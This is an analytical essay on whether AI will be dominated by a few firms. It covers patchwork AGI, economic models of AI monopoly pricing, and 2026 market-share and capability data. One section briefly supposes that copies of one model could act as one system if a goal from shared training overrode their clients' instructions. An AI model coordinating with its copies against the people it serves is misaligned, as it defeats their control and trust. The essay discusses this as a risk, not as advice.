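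*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. For example, one agent could plan a financial report, a second could search for company filings, a third could extract the figures and a fourth could run the calculations.

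The economic argument for many systems is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost a little less. Shared protocols would link agents into a network by letting them find and call on one another. General ability could emerge from this network gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to agents.

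Another of their premises is weaker now than in 2025, when they could point out that most models managed only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single model has less need of a team to do what it cannot. The cost argument does not depend on models being limited to short tasks.

A patchwork of independent AI agents could also be concentrated if most requests passed through one company's orchestrator. That company could decide which agents got work, much as a search engine determines which websites get visitors, so thousands of agents might depend on a single platform.

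Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single mind more firmly. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts did not need to understand the whole economy the accounts supported. They also give experimental evidence from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models often produce an internal debate between several points of view, and accuracy on hard problems improved when the researchers amplified these debates.

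This is good evidence that varied perspectives help with reasoning, but weaker evidence that AI will have many suppliers, because the whole debate takes place inside one model that one company may own.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a similar case about scientific discovery. They say diverse teams search more widely, are slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can have some members take risks while others are cautious. For decades most researchers thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A few kept working on the rival idea that a bacterial infection caused them, which turned out to be right.

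Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about problem-solvers who take turns improving an answer. Each has a fixed set of methods and stops when none of them helps. A diverse group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, so it can beat a group of the best individuals if those individuals all use similar methods. By the same reasoning, ten identical problem-solvers get stuck exactly where one does, which limits what copies can add.

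Language models are less rigid, since different instructions can make copies of the same model approach a problem in different ways. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of such copies can gain from this. They observe that today's groups of agents often benefit from dividing up work rather than from real specialisation. If diversity proves essential, a large company could still train several different models and keep them all in-house.

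### Many agents, one model

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be much alike. He reasoned that because training is so expensive, most systems in use will be copies or fine-tuned versions of a few models. In his view, they will tend to share goals and flaws, so developers will probably succeed or fail with almost all of them at once.

A million agents might run on three models from two companies. The number of agents determines how much work they can do at once, while the number of models affects how many independent mistakes they can make. If any model has a 1 per cent chance of having a particular fault, then among 100 agents running on separately designed models, one would have it on average. Among 100 copies of the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all have it and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The expected number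 of faulty agents is the same, but only the copies are likely to fail together.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He thought "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything.

Copies can also coordinate unusually well. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and that a coordinating agent could deal with each copy directly, without layers of managers. Shared origins reduce conflicts of purpose.

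Copies of the same model do not automatically act as a unit. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, each copy may push for its own client. The copies would act as one system if they followed the same instructions, or if some goal from their shared training overrode their clients' instructions. Bostrom notes that even the inhabitants of a singleton could pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

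### Why agents might favour very large firms

AI agents could concentrate the economy even if many companies sold models, because they change how large a business can usefully grow. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that one giant firm does not produce everything because coordination inside a firm has costs too. Managers have limited time, employees cannot pass on everything they know, and some avoid work.

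*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that these limits may not apply to AI agents, which can share information almost instantly and can be designed not to shirk. A firm that uses agents could also have its own data feedback loop, using data from their work to improve one agent and then copying the improvement to all the others.

Agents could also help a firm move into other industries, if what they learn in one industry applies in another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms merge or split according to the value of combining their abilities. As the cost of managing different abilities falls and more markets need the same abilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large firms that each operate in many industries. A gradual fall in costs could therefore produce little visible change for years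 and then a rapid wave of mergers.

Cheaper coordination can also favour small firms, because agents can find suppliers, compare offers and negotiate contracts. If a task costs $10 to coordinate in-house and $8 to arrange with an outside supplier, the firm buys it from the supplier. If agents cut those costs to $2 in-house and $4 outside, the firm takes over the task. If the costs fall to $4 in-house and $2 outside instead, it keeps buying. Patchwork AGI relies on cheap coordination between separate agents, while the case for giant firms relies on coordination being even cheaper within one owner's group.

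Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not always harm consumers. A few very large firms could keep prices low if they competed with each other in every industry.

### What reasoning can establish without data

Arguments of this kind can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. Kokotajlo's model refutes the claim that a leader must out-innovate everyone else combined. The Engelbart case shows that building tools that improve tools does not guarantee a takeover. Neither result establishes how likely one AI company is to pull away, and Kokotajlo's figure of 30 per cent was a personal judgement.

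Testing these arguments also requires measurements, such as how much AI speeds up research and how long rivals need to copy it. Measured gaps between companies' models show the lead at one moment, but not how much progress that lead would represent if research sped up. It is even harder to measure how strongly AI's improvements feed back into further improvements. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky called the economics of an intelligence explosion an open problem. Genewein and colleagues propose looking for regular patterns in early self-improvement that could predict where it will level off, though no earlier technology provides a precedent for fitting those patterns.

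Early data could be misleading even if the simple growth equation were exactly right. If ability takes 12 months to double the first time, it would become infinite after about 15 years with r at 1.1, while with r at 0.9 each doubling would take longer than the last. After two years, ability would be 4.2 times its starting level in the first case and 3.8 times in the second, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

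## Economic models of how a dominant AI supplier would affect prices, wages and importing countries

Economists can work out what a dominant AI company would charge and who would bear the cost, though nobody knows whether any company will become dominant. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys all its AI from one foreign company. They find that AI can leave such a country poorer, even though it makes the country's firms more productive.

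### A country that imports its AI

The model economy has two sectors, and both sell only domestically. In one, many firms sell slightly different products and can use AI. The other cannot use AI and relies on human labour.

In the model, a firm that adopts AI still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones. The displaced unskilled workers all find jobs in the other sector, so nobody is unemployed. But as more of them move there, each extra worker adds less output, and their wage falls.

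Each firm adopts AI if it raises the firm's own profit. The firm has no reason to consider that displaced workers will earn less everywhere, or that its payments for AI will leave the country. The country as a whole can therefore lose even if every firm chooses sensibly.

The supplier can charge firms in two ways: a usage fee for each unit they produce with AI, or an access fee, which is a fixed sum for using AI at all.

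A usage fee raises the cost of every unit, and firms pass this on to their customers. An access fee leaves the cost of one more unit unchanged, but each firm has to sell more to cover it, so the market supports fewer firms. Their number is

$$N = \frac{S}{\sigma(L+a)}$$

where S is what households spend on the sector's products, L is a fixed licence fee that each firm pays at home, and a is the access fee. The number σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Fewer firms means less variety, which the model counts as a loss to households.

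In textbook cases with a fixed number of firms, a monopolist earns the most by keeping the usage fee low and taking its profit through the access fee, because a fixed charge does not discourage use. Here the access fee drives firms out of the market, so the supplier typically takes its profit through both fees.

### The most a supplier can charge

The supplier cannot raise its fees without limit, because firms can go back to working without AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the limit the adoption frontier. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is

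$$u_{max} = c\left(\frac{L}{L+a}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} - h$$

where c is what a unit costs to make without AI, and h is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm with AI still needs for each unit. A higher access fee lowers the usage fee that firms will tolerate.

As an invented example, suppose households spend $3 million a year on the sector's products and the licence fee is $10,000. A unit costs $8 to make without AI, and $1 in skilled labour plus the usage fee with it. If σ is 3, each firm sets its price at one and a half times its unit cost. For simplicity, wages and household spending stay fixed.

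The supplier earns most with a usage fee of $3 and an access fee of $30,000. A unit then costs $4 to make and sells for $6. The market supports 25 firms, each with sales of $120,000. After unit costs, each firm has a third of that left, $40,000, which exactly covers its two fixed fees.

A firm that gave up AI would save the $30,000 access fee, but its price would double to $12 and its sales would drop to $30,000. The $10,000 left after unit costs would just cover its licence fee. The firm would be equally well off without AI, so the supplier can't charge it any more.

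| Illustration | Usage fee | Access fee | Product price | Firms | Cost to households, adjusted for variety | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sets both fees | $3.00 | $30,000 | $6.00 | 25 | 100 | $2.25 million |
| Government bans the access fee | $7.00 | $0 | $12.00 | 100 | 100 | $1.75 million |
| Government caps the usage fee | $2.20 | $52,500 | $4.80 | 16 | 100 | $2.22 million |
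| Government limits both | $3.00 | $0 | $6.00 | 100 | 50 | $1.50 million |

If the government bans the access fee, the supplier more than doubles the usage fee. More firms survive, but their products cost twice as much. If the government caps the usage fee instead, products get cheaper, but nine of the 25 firms disappear and the supplier loses less than 2 per cent of its revenue. In both cases the supplier can still charge so much that firms are no better off with AI than without it, so households gain nothing overall from the changes in prices and variety. They gain only when the government limits both fees. A ban on the access fee does keep more money in the country, because the supplier's total revenue falls.

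Wages also affect the most the supplier can charge. When most firms adopt AI, unskilled wages fall, which makes it cheaper for a firm to hire people instead and forces the supplier to charge less. If the supplier charges the most it can, consumer prices therefore fall only as far as the lower wages alone would have reduced them, for a given level of household spending.

The limit can rise over time if a country loses the ability to work without AI. Athey and Scott Morton warn that domestic skills and supply chains may be costly to rebuild. If the cost of making a unit without AI rose from $8 to $12 in the example, a supplier that charges no access fee could raise its usage fee from $7 to $11 without improving its product.

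### Double harm

Athey and Scott Morton identify conditions for what they call double harm, in which displaced workers lose when AI arrives at a low price and lose again when the price goes up. Normally, a higher price for a technology helps the workers it displaced, because firms use less of it and hire some of them back.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and spends half of it on products that firms can make with AI. Cheap AI lowers the price of those products by 20 per cent, but the worker loses their job and finds another that pays $800. That wage buys about as much as $890 did before, so the worker has lost around 11 per cent of their purchasing power. The AI supplier then raises its fees until the products return to their original price. The worker's wage rises to $820, but it buys only what $820 did before AI.

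The higher fee does not bring the old job back because each firm in the model either uses AI or does not. A small increase in the fee raises the price of firms' products without changing how firms make them. A large enough increase would make firms abandon AI and rehire people, but the supplier would then lose its customers.

The unskilled worker's wage rises slightly because, when the AI-using sector shrinks, some skilled workers move to the other sector, where they can make unskilled workers more productive. If the two groups can easily replace each other there, this effect is weak and both lose. Unskilled workers may gain from a higher AI price if the work needs both groups in nearly fixed proportions, as when a nurse needs several assistants.

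In a more standard model, where both sectors sell abroad at world prices, it is harder for unskilled workers to lose both when AI gets cheaper and when its price later rises. Cheaper AI always raises national income in this model, and a change in its price helps one group of workers while hurting the other. Unskilled workers lose twice only if firms change methods twice. In the paper's example, firms start with three unskilled workers for every skilled one. As AI gets cheaper, they switch to a method that relies mainly on skilled workers. When it becomes very cheap, they switch to one that needs few people, three quarters of them unskilled. A price increase then shrinks a sector that again employs mostly unskilled workers.

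### Where the profits go

The result depends mainly on AI profits leaving the country. In the first row of the table, the foreign supplier takes $2.25 million of the $3 million that households spend. If local people owned the supplier, much of this money could return to them as dividends or through taxes. When it goes abroad, national income falls, households spend less and fewer firms survive. If households spend half their income on the AI-using sector and σ is 3, a 10 per cent fall in income lowers welfare in the model by about 12 per cent, because households also lose variety.

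This assumption fits a country that has no AI industry. Athey and Scott Morton argue that it can also approximate a country whose own AI companies share little of their profit with the wider population. The assumption fits the United States less well if many Americans benefit from the profits through their pensions or taxes.

The model also leaves out exports, although a country normally has to sell something abroad to pay for its imports. Adding them could make the outcome better or worse, because a country could export more of what AI helps it produce, but prices for those exports may fall if every country adopts AI. Athey and Scott Morton expect that some traded services, such as call centres, may shrink substantially.

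Displaced workers would also lose much less if other sectors could use them well. Governments could pay for more teaching, nursing and care, and train people for those jobs. AI could help too, by making newcomers productive sooner. The model shows how AI could make an importing country poorer, but not how likely this is, because it is not an estimate for any real country.

It also assumes that firms have nowhere else to buy AI. In the example, a rival offering an equally good model for a $1 usage fee and no access fee would bring the product price down to $3. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes today's models as fairly interchangeable and easy to switch between, which makes such a rival plausible. But it predicts that customers will become more locked in as AI developers sell more complete products to businesses.

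### How people pay for AI

*Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025), by the MIT economist Catherine Tucker, is the published response to the model. On the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025), Tucker described the fear of a "double whammy", in which people lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains from AI. She argued that this outcome depends heavily on whether AI companies earn their money from subscriptions, advertising or sales to other businesses.

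Her example is the web browser of the late 1990s. Browsers had a menu of "channels" that led to companies such as Disney, and people worried that Microsoft would charge large sums for a good position. Such a charge would have worked like an access fee, since only big media companies could have afforded it. But the menus soon disappeared, advertising paid for much of the web, and publishing became easier.

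The comparison is weaker for AI that businesses buy as an input, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Advertising may pay for a free chatbot, but it is unlikely to pay for the AI that processes a bank's loans. Tucker agreed that sales to businesses raise the different question of how much of a supplier's price is passed on to consumers, given the competition among suppliers and among their customers. She also pointed out that predictions about how hard it would be to enter the AI market had been wrong.

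### Concentration among firms that use AI

An access fee reduces the number of firms in the market, but the spread of AI can also help small firms catch up. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which firms differ in size and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI.

Large firms adopt first because they can spread the cost over more sales. As AI gets cheaper, they use more of it and take customers from smaller rivals, so concentration rises. Once AI is cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt it, they win some of those customers back. In the model, concentration starts to fall when about 15 per cent of firms use AI.

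The paper cites a survey in which about 18 per cent of American businesses were using AI around the end of 2025, and concludes that concentration should fall from that point. That share is only slightly past the level at which concentration peaks in the model, and the version of the model fitted to American data has just 15.2 per cent of firms using AI. The forecast is therefore sensitive to small errors in the location of the peak.

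Data on listed companies partly support the model. Firooz and colleagues measured AI use by the share of advertised jobs that called for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated. Growth one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about 30 per cent in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration. Between 2019 and 2025 the link nearly disappeared. These are correlations, and something other than AI may have caused the rise in concentration.

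Markups, the gap between firms' prices and their costs, grew faster in both periods in industries where the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew faster, so this link with AI did not fade in the same way. The model's explanation is that cheaper AI lowers firms' costs, and firms keep part of the saving instead of passing it all on to customers.

The results do not contradict Athey and Scott Morton's, because Firooz and colleagues assume that many companies supply AI and that the profits go to domestic households. A dominant supplier could charge a large access fee, which would act as an extra adoption cost. This could undo the benefit to small firms and weaken competition among the firms that use AI.

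### What a supplier that cared about society would charge

Some AI companies say that they aim to benefit society as well as their shareholders. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what prices such a company should set if it had a monopoly. They start from Lerner's rule, a standard formula for a monopolist's most profitable price, and add a term M for the company's motives:

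$$\frac{P-C}{P} = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

Here P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. Concern for overall welfare generally moves M towards 0, where P equals C. Concern about disrupting people's jobs raises it, because a higher price slows the spread of AI.

If a unit costs $3 to supply and ε is 4, the most profitable price is $4. A company with an M of 0.5 would charge about $3.43, and one with an M of 1.5 would charge $4.80.

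Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 American jobs, assuming AI could do each one at half the cost of a person. For every job, the gains from wider access to AI far outweighed the harm from greater inequality, because the losses did not fall mainly on low-income workers. A company that cared about both profit and welfare should therefore charge less than a normal monopolist. If it cared about profit and stable jobs instead, it should charge more at first, while workers were still moving to other work.

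On this basis they argue against taxing AI to protect workers. A monopolist already keeps AI scarce and expensive, so a tax would make it even scarcer and hurt consumers while giving workers little extra protection. The argument weakens if suppliers compete, because competition brings prices closer to cost. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

Both papers conclude that monopoly prices for AI are usually too high, but they differ on how those prices affect displaced workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, AI and people do the same kind of work side by side, so more expensive AI raises the wages of the people who still do it. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms have already replaced those people and don't rehire them when the price of AI rises slightly. Which model fits better depends on whether firms adjust their use of AI gradually or reorganise around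 it all at once.

The two models also differ in how they count the supplier's profits. Lehr and Restrepo count them as a benefit, so they weigh customers' gains from a lower price against investors' losses. The government of a country that imports AI would have little reason to count foreign investors' losses, so it would want a lower price than Lehr and Restrepo's formula gives.

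## Market data on how concentrated AI is in 2026

In December 2026, dozens of companies sell AI models, but far fewer sell the chips and computing power that run them. Athey and Scott Morton's model, by contrast, describes an economy with a single AI supplier.

### Chips, cloud and business customers

Concentration is highest at the bottom of the AI stack, where ASML has its monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines.

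Computing power is less concentrated. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). With that share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) could be above or below the US threshold of 1,800. The three companies contribute about 1,480 points if they are equal in size, and about 1,960 if one has 40 per cent of the market and the others about 13 per cent each.

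Shortages give suppliers more power over their customers, even when there are many suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A customer who wants to leave one cloud company may find that the others have no spare capacity.

The market for models sold to businesses is the hardest to measure, because many of its contracts are private. Akimitsu's low concentration index for one model-routing service suggests fairly even competition, but developers who use such a service probably want to switch models easily, which may matter less to a bank with a long contract.

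Some consumer AI brands are also business customers of other AI companies. Perplexity, for example, sends its users' questions to other companies' models, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing agency Momentic.

### ChatGPT's share of consumer use

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share differ widely depending on what they measure. Sensor Tower, which tracks the use of apps and websites, counted users and put ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent at the end of May 2026, with Google's Gemini at 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3 per cent, according to Europa Press' *Claude de Anthropic y Gemini de Google logran que ChatGPT baje* (2026). The marketing agency Graphite counted how often people used each service and put ChatGPT above 81 per cent in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

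Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) describes its measure as unique users across mobile apps and the web. Someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop should count once, but someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears to count once for each service. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. These numbers match the stated shares only if the whole market has about 2.4 billion users, which looks like every service's users added together.

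The number of people who use an AI assistant could be as low as 1.1 billion, if they all use ChatGPT, or as high as 2.4 billion, if nobody uses more than one assistant. ChatGPT could therefore reach between 46 and 100 per cent of users. The true figure is probably well above 46 per cent, because using more than one assistant is common. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of website data by the OECD's AI team, found that people who use smaller chatbots almost always also use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

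In *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, the agency Graphite counts sessions, meaning visits to a website and periods of use in an app. Graphite says it did not count users because it had no way to correct for people who use several assistants.

Counting users and counting sessions can produce very different market shares. Suppose 100 people all use ChatGPT 20 times a month, and 60 of them also use Gemini five times a month. Adding up each product's users gives ChatGPT a share of 62.5 per cent (100 of 160), while adding up sessions gives it 87 per cent (2,000 of 2,300). Both figures are correct, even though all 100 people use ChatGPT.

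Momentic counts only website visits and gets 56.6 per cent for ChatGPT in October. Momentic and Graphite both use Similarweb data, so most of the difference between their figures comes from apps. Of ChatGPT's 61 billion sessions in September, only about 6 billion were website visits. A website visit continues until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, but app sessions have no fixed rule, so three quick looks might count as three sessions in the app but only one visit on the website. Graphite's method may therefore exaggerate ChatGPT's lead, while Momentic's leaves out most of ChatGPT's use.

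| What is counted | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, added across services | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Website visits, seven services | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | About 3,970 |
| Website and app sessions, six services | September | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | At least 6,561 |

In Sensor Tower's figures, the three largest services contribute 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026 points. Each of the others has less than 5 per cent, and together they add at most about 75 points. In Graphite's figures, ChatGPT alone contributes at least 81² = 6,561 points.

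Time spent gives a result in between. Huang reports that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 100 on Gemini and 120 on Claude. If those averages apply to all the monthly users, ChatGPT has about 71 per cent of the time people spend on the three. Epoch AI points out that time is also an imperfect measure of use, because a model can do far more work in one session than in another.

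Smaller services' shares are even less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the data firm Apptopia estimated Elon Musk's Grok had 15.2 per cent of the app market, while Sensor Tower put it below 5 per cent in May. Another tracker, Statcounter, showed ChatGPT's share falling from 80 to 52 per cent between September and October. Momentic thinks Statcounter measures how often assistants send people to other websites, which would explain why its figures can change so much without a similar change in use.

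### What the merger guidelines make of these numbers

All three measures put consumer assistants far above 1,800, the threshold in the guidelines that the US competition agencies issued in 2023. The Trump administration's agencies kept those guidelines in force (WilmerHale, *Here to Stay?*, 2025), and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still shaping merger reviews. The market would also exceed the previous guidelines' threshold of 2,500 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

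The guidelines apply when companies want to merge. A high HHI is not illegal in itself. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the agencies presume that a merger of competitors is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market.

When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

$$(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2=2ab$$

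If OpenAI's market share is 46.4 per cent, buying a rival with about 1.1 per cent of the market would cause a 100-point rise. If its share is 81 per cent, a rival with 0.6 per cent would be enough. The choice of measure therefore makes little difference to how easily OpenAI could buy another popular assistant.

Momentic's figures show that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell for website visits from about 6,040 in February 2025 to 3,840 in April 2026, then rose slightly to 3,970 by October. ChatGPT's total visits barely changed over roughly the same period. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's falling share to growth in the rest of the market.

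Market shares also vary widely by country. ChatGPT had 62.9 per cent of American website visits in October, but in September Gemini narrowly led it in Italy. DeepSeek had 73 per cent of visits to the seven services in China, although that count omits Doubao and other large Chinese assistants.

### How close the best models are

The leading developers are much closer in capability than in number of users. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the best models from four American companies were within about four points of one another in May 2026.

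| Developer | Model | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, open-weight | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

The ranges overlap so much that the first four could easily be in a different order. Meta's model was nearly level with Google's, yet Sensor Tower put Meta's assistant at less than 5 per cent of the market in the same month, so capability does not explain most of the difference in user numbers.

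The developers looked less equal in November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 on its index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Meta's score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of the model.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, up from three months in October 2025. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and a September estimate of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

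Measuring the gap between open and closed AI models in months can make it sound smaller than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a new open model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60, and the calculation cannot predict how long an open model will take to reach that score.

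A company may be able to stay a few months behind the frontier while training its models with much less computing power than the leaders use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the comparison leaves out the experiments run before training.

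Models behind the frontier can also be very capable. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Entry, switching and prices

Many companies continue to release new models. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported.

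Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, another open-weight model. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. That works out at roughly an eighth of the cost per solved task. Ergo gives customers another model to choose from, but its maker already owns one of the largest cloud services.

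American companies are also adopting Chinese open-weight models. A November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record. The chairs considered this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, a company can become dependent on a model even when it has its own copy and pays the model's developer nothing.

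Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge for ordinary work. Tunguz calculated in July that the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15 per cent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 per cent less.

Prices for the most capable models are harder to compare. In Momentic's comparison, the price of output from OpenAI's main model fell from $30 to $10 per million tokens between May and October. But the October price is for a mid-range model, and OpenAI charged $50 for its best one. Google's price fell from $12 to $10, but the $10 was an introductory offer on a model whose normal price is $20. Prices fell most clearly for cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs 50 cents per million tokens of output.

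Consumers can switch quickly when they have a reason. OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War in early 2026 led many people to delete ChatGPT. Huang reports that uninstalls peaked in mid-March at about 200 per cent above average, and that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Visits to Claude's website more than doubled in a month. ChatGPT then regained its lead in downloads, and its website traffic stayed within its usual range, so many people may have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

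A large share can also disappear quickly. DeepSeek's share of website visits fell from 12.1 per cent in February 2025, just after its breakthrough, to 3.5 per cent in October 2026. Perplexity lost 60 per cent of its visits in a year. Google, by contrast, has held nearly nine-tenths of web search for years. No one could have told from a single month's figures whether DeepSeek's surge would last.

A company's lasting power depends more on what it controls than on its market share. Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) names four areas where large technology companies can hold back rivals: computing power, data, access to models and product distribution. Google can promote Gemini through Android and its other services, and Meta can put its assistant inside apps that billions of people already use. Microsoft's Copilot has only 0.7 per cent of website visits, but most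 people use it inside Windows and Office. Microsoft also rents computing power to other AI companies.

Market shares also leave out products that a company decides not to sell. Corrigan recounts that AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States, invented an answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of harming its main business.

### What a bust could do to the market

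West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion for the full year. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore depends on investors in a way that the four larger companies do not.

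Those investors could lose confidence. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has compared AI spending to the booms in canals, railroads and the internet, all of which ended in recessions. The bank warned of "a protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint (Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). Railroad construction in the United States went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at nearly 5 per cent of the economy (Fortune, June 2026).

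Wheeler warns that dominant AI companies could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. The railroads are also a precedent for this kind of consolidation. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, seven groups eventually controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage.

The argument depends on which companies run out of money first. The largest have paid for much of their AI spending with profits from other businesses, so they could keep going while independent developers failed. But West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half that amount in cash. A severe bust could leave them without enough money to buy other companies.

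Some independent developers have also built up reserves. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Open-weight models would remain available even if their developers failed, and Princeton CITP suggests that others could build on them after a crash.

Under the merger guidelines, US agencies would challenge some rescues more readily than others. If Google bought Anthropic, the HHI would rise by about 570 points on Sensor Tower's figures, and the agencies would presume the deal unlawful. The companies could still argue that Anthropic would otherwise fail. US merger law allows this defence, and a bust would make it more plausible.

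The HHI for website visits would rise by only about 80 points if Microsoft bought OpenAI, because Copilot's share is small. It would not rise at all if Amazon bought Anthropic, because Momentic's ranking includes no Amazon assistant. Either purchase would join a frontier developer to one of the largest cloud companies. The agencies can challenge vertical deals like these, but they would need evidence of harm other than a rise in the HHI.

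## What court records and field experiments on search engines show

Google's hold on web search is the closest precedent for a dominant AI platform. An American court has examined how Google kept that hold, and a team of economists paid some users to try a rival search engine to learn why people stay with Google.

### From many search engines to one

In the late 1990s, people could choose among AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and other search engines. These engines copied the text of websites into an index and returned the pages whose words best matched a query. *The Future of Search* (MacKenzie, 2025) describes how website owners exploited this by filling their pages with irrelevant words, often hidden by matching their colour to the background. As a result, a search for beach holidays could return a list of porn sites.

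Google, founded in 1998, judged pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, and gave more weight to links from pages that were well linked. Spammers could put any words on their own pages, but it was harder to get respected sites to link to those pages. Google had to copy nearly the whole web to use this method, because the links to a page are on other people's sites. Its engineers built the computers for this from cheap PC parts, and by June 2000 they had collected more than a billion pages.

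Even critics of Google, such as Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, accept that it first won the market with a better product. The institute campaigns against monopolies and filed a brief supporting the government's case. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects to what Google did later to keep the market.

### What the court found in 2024

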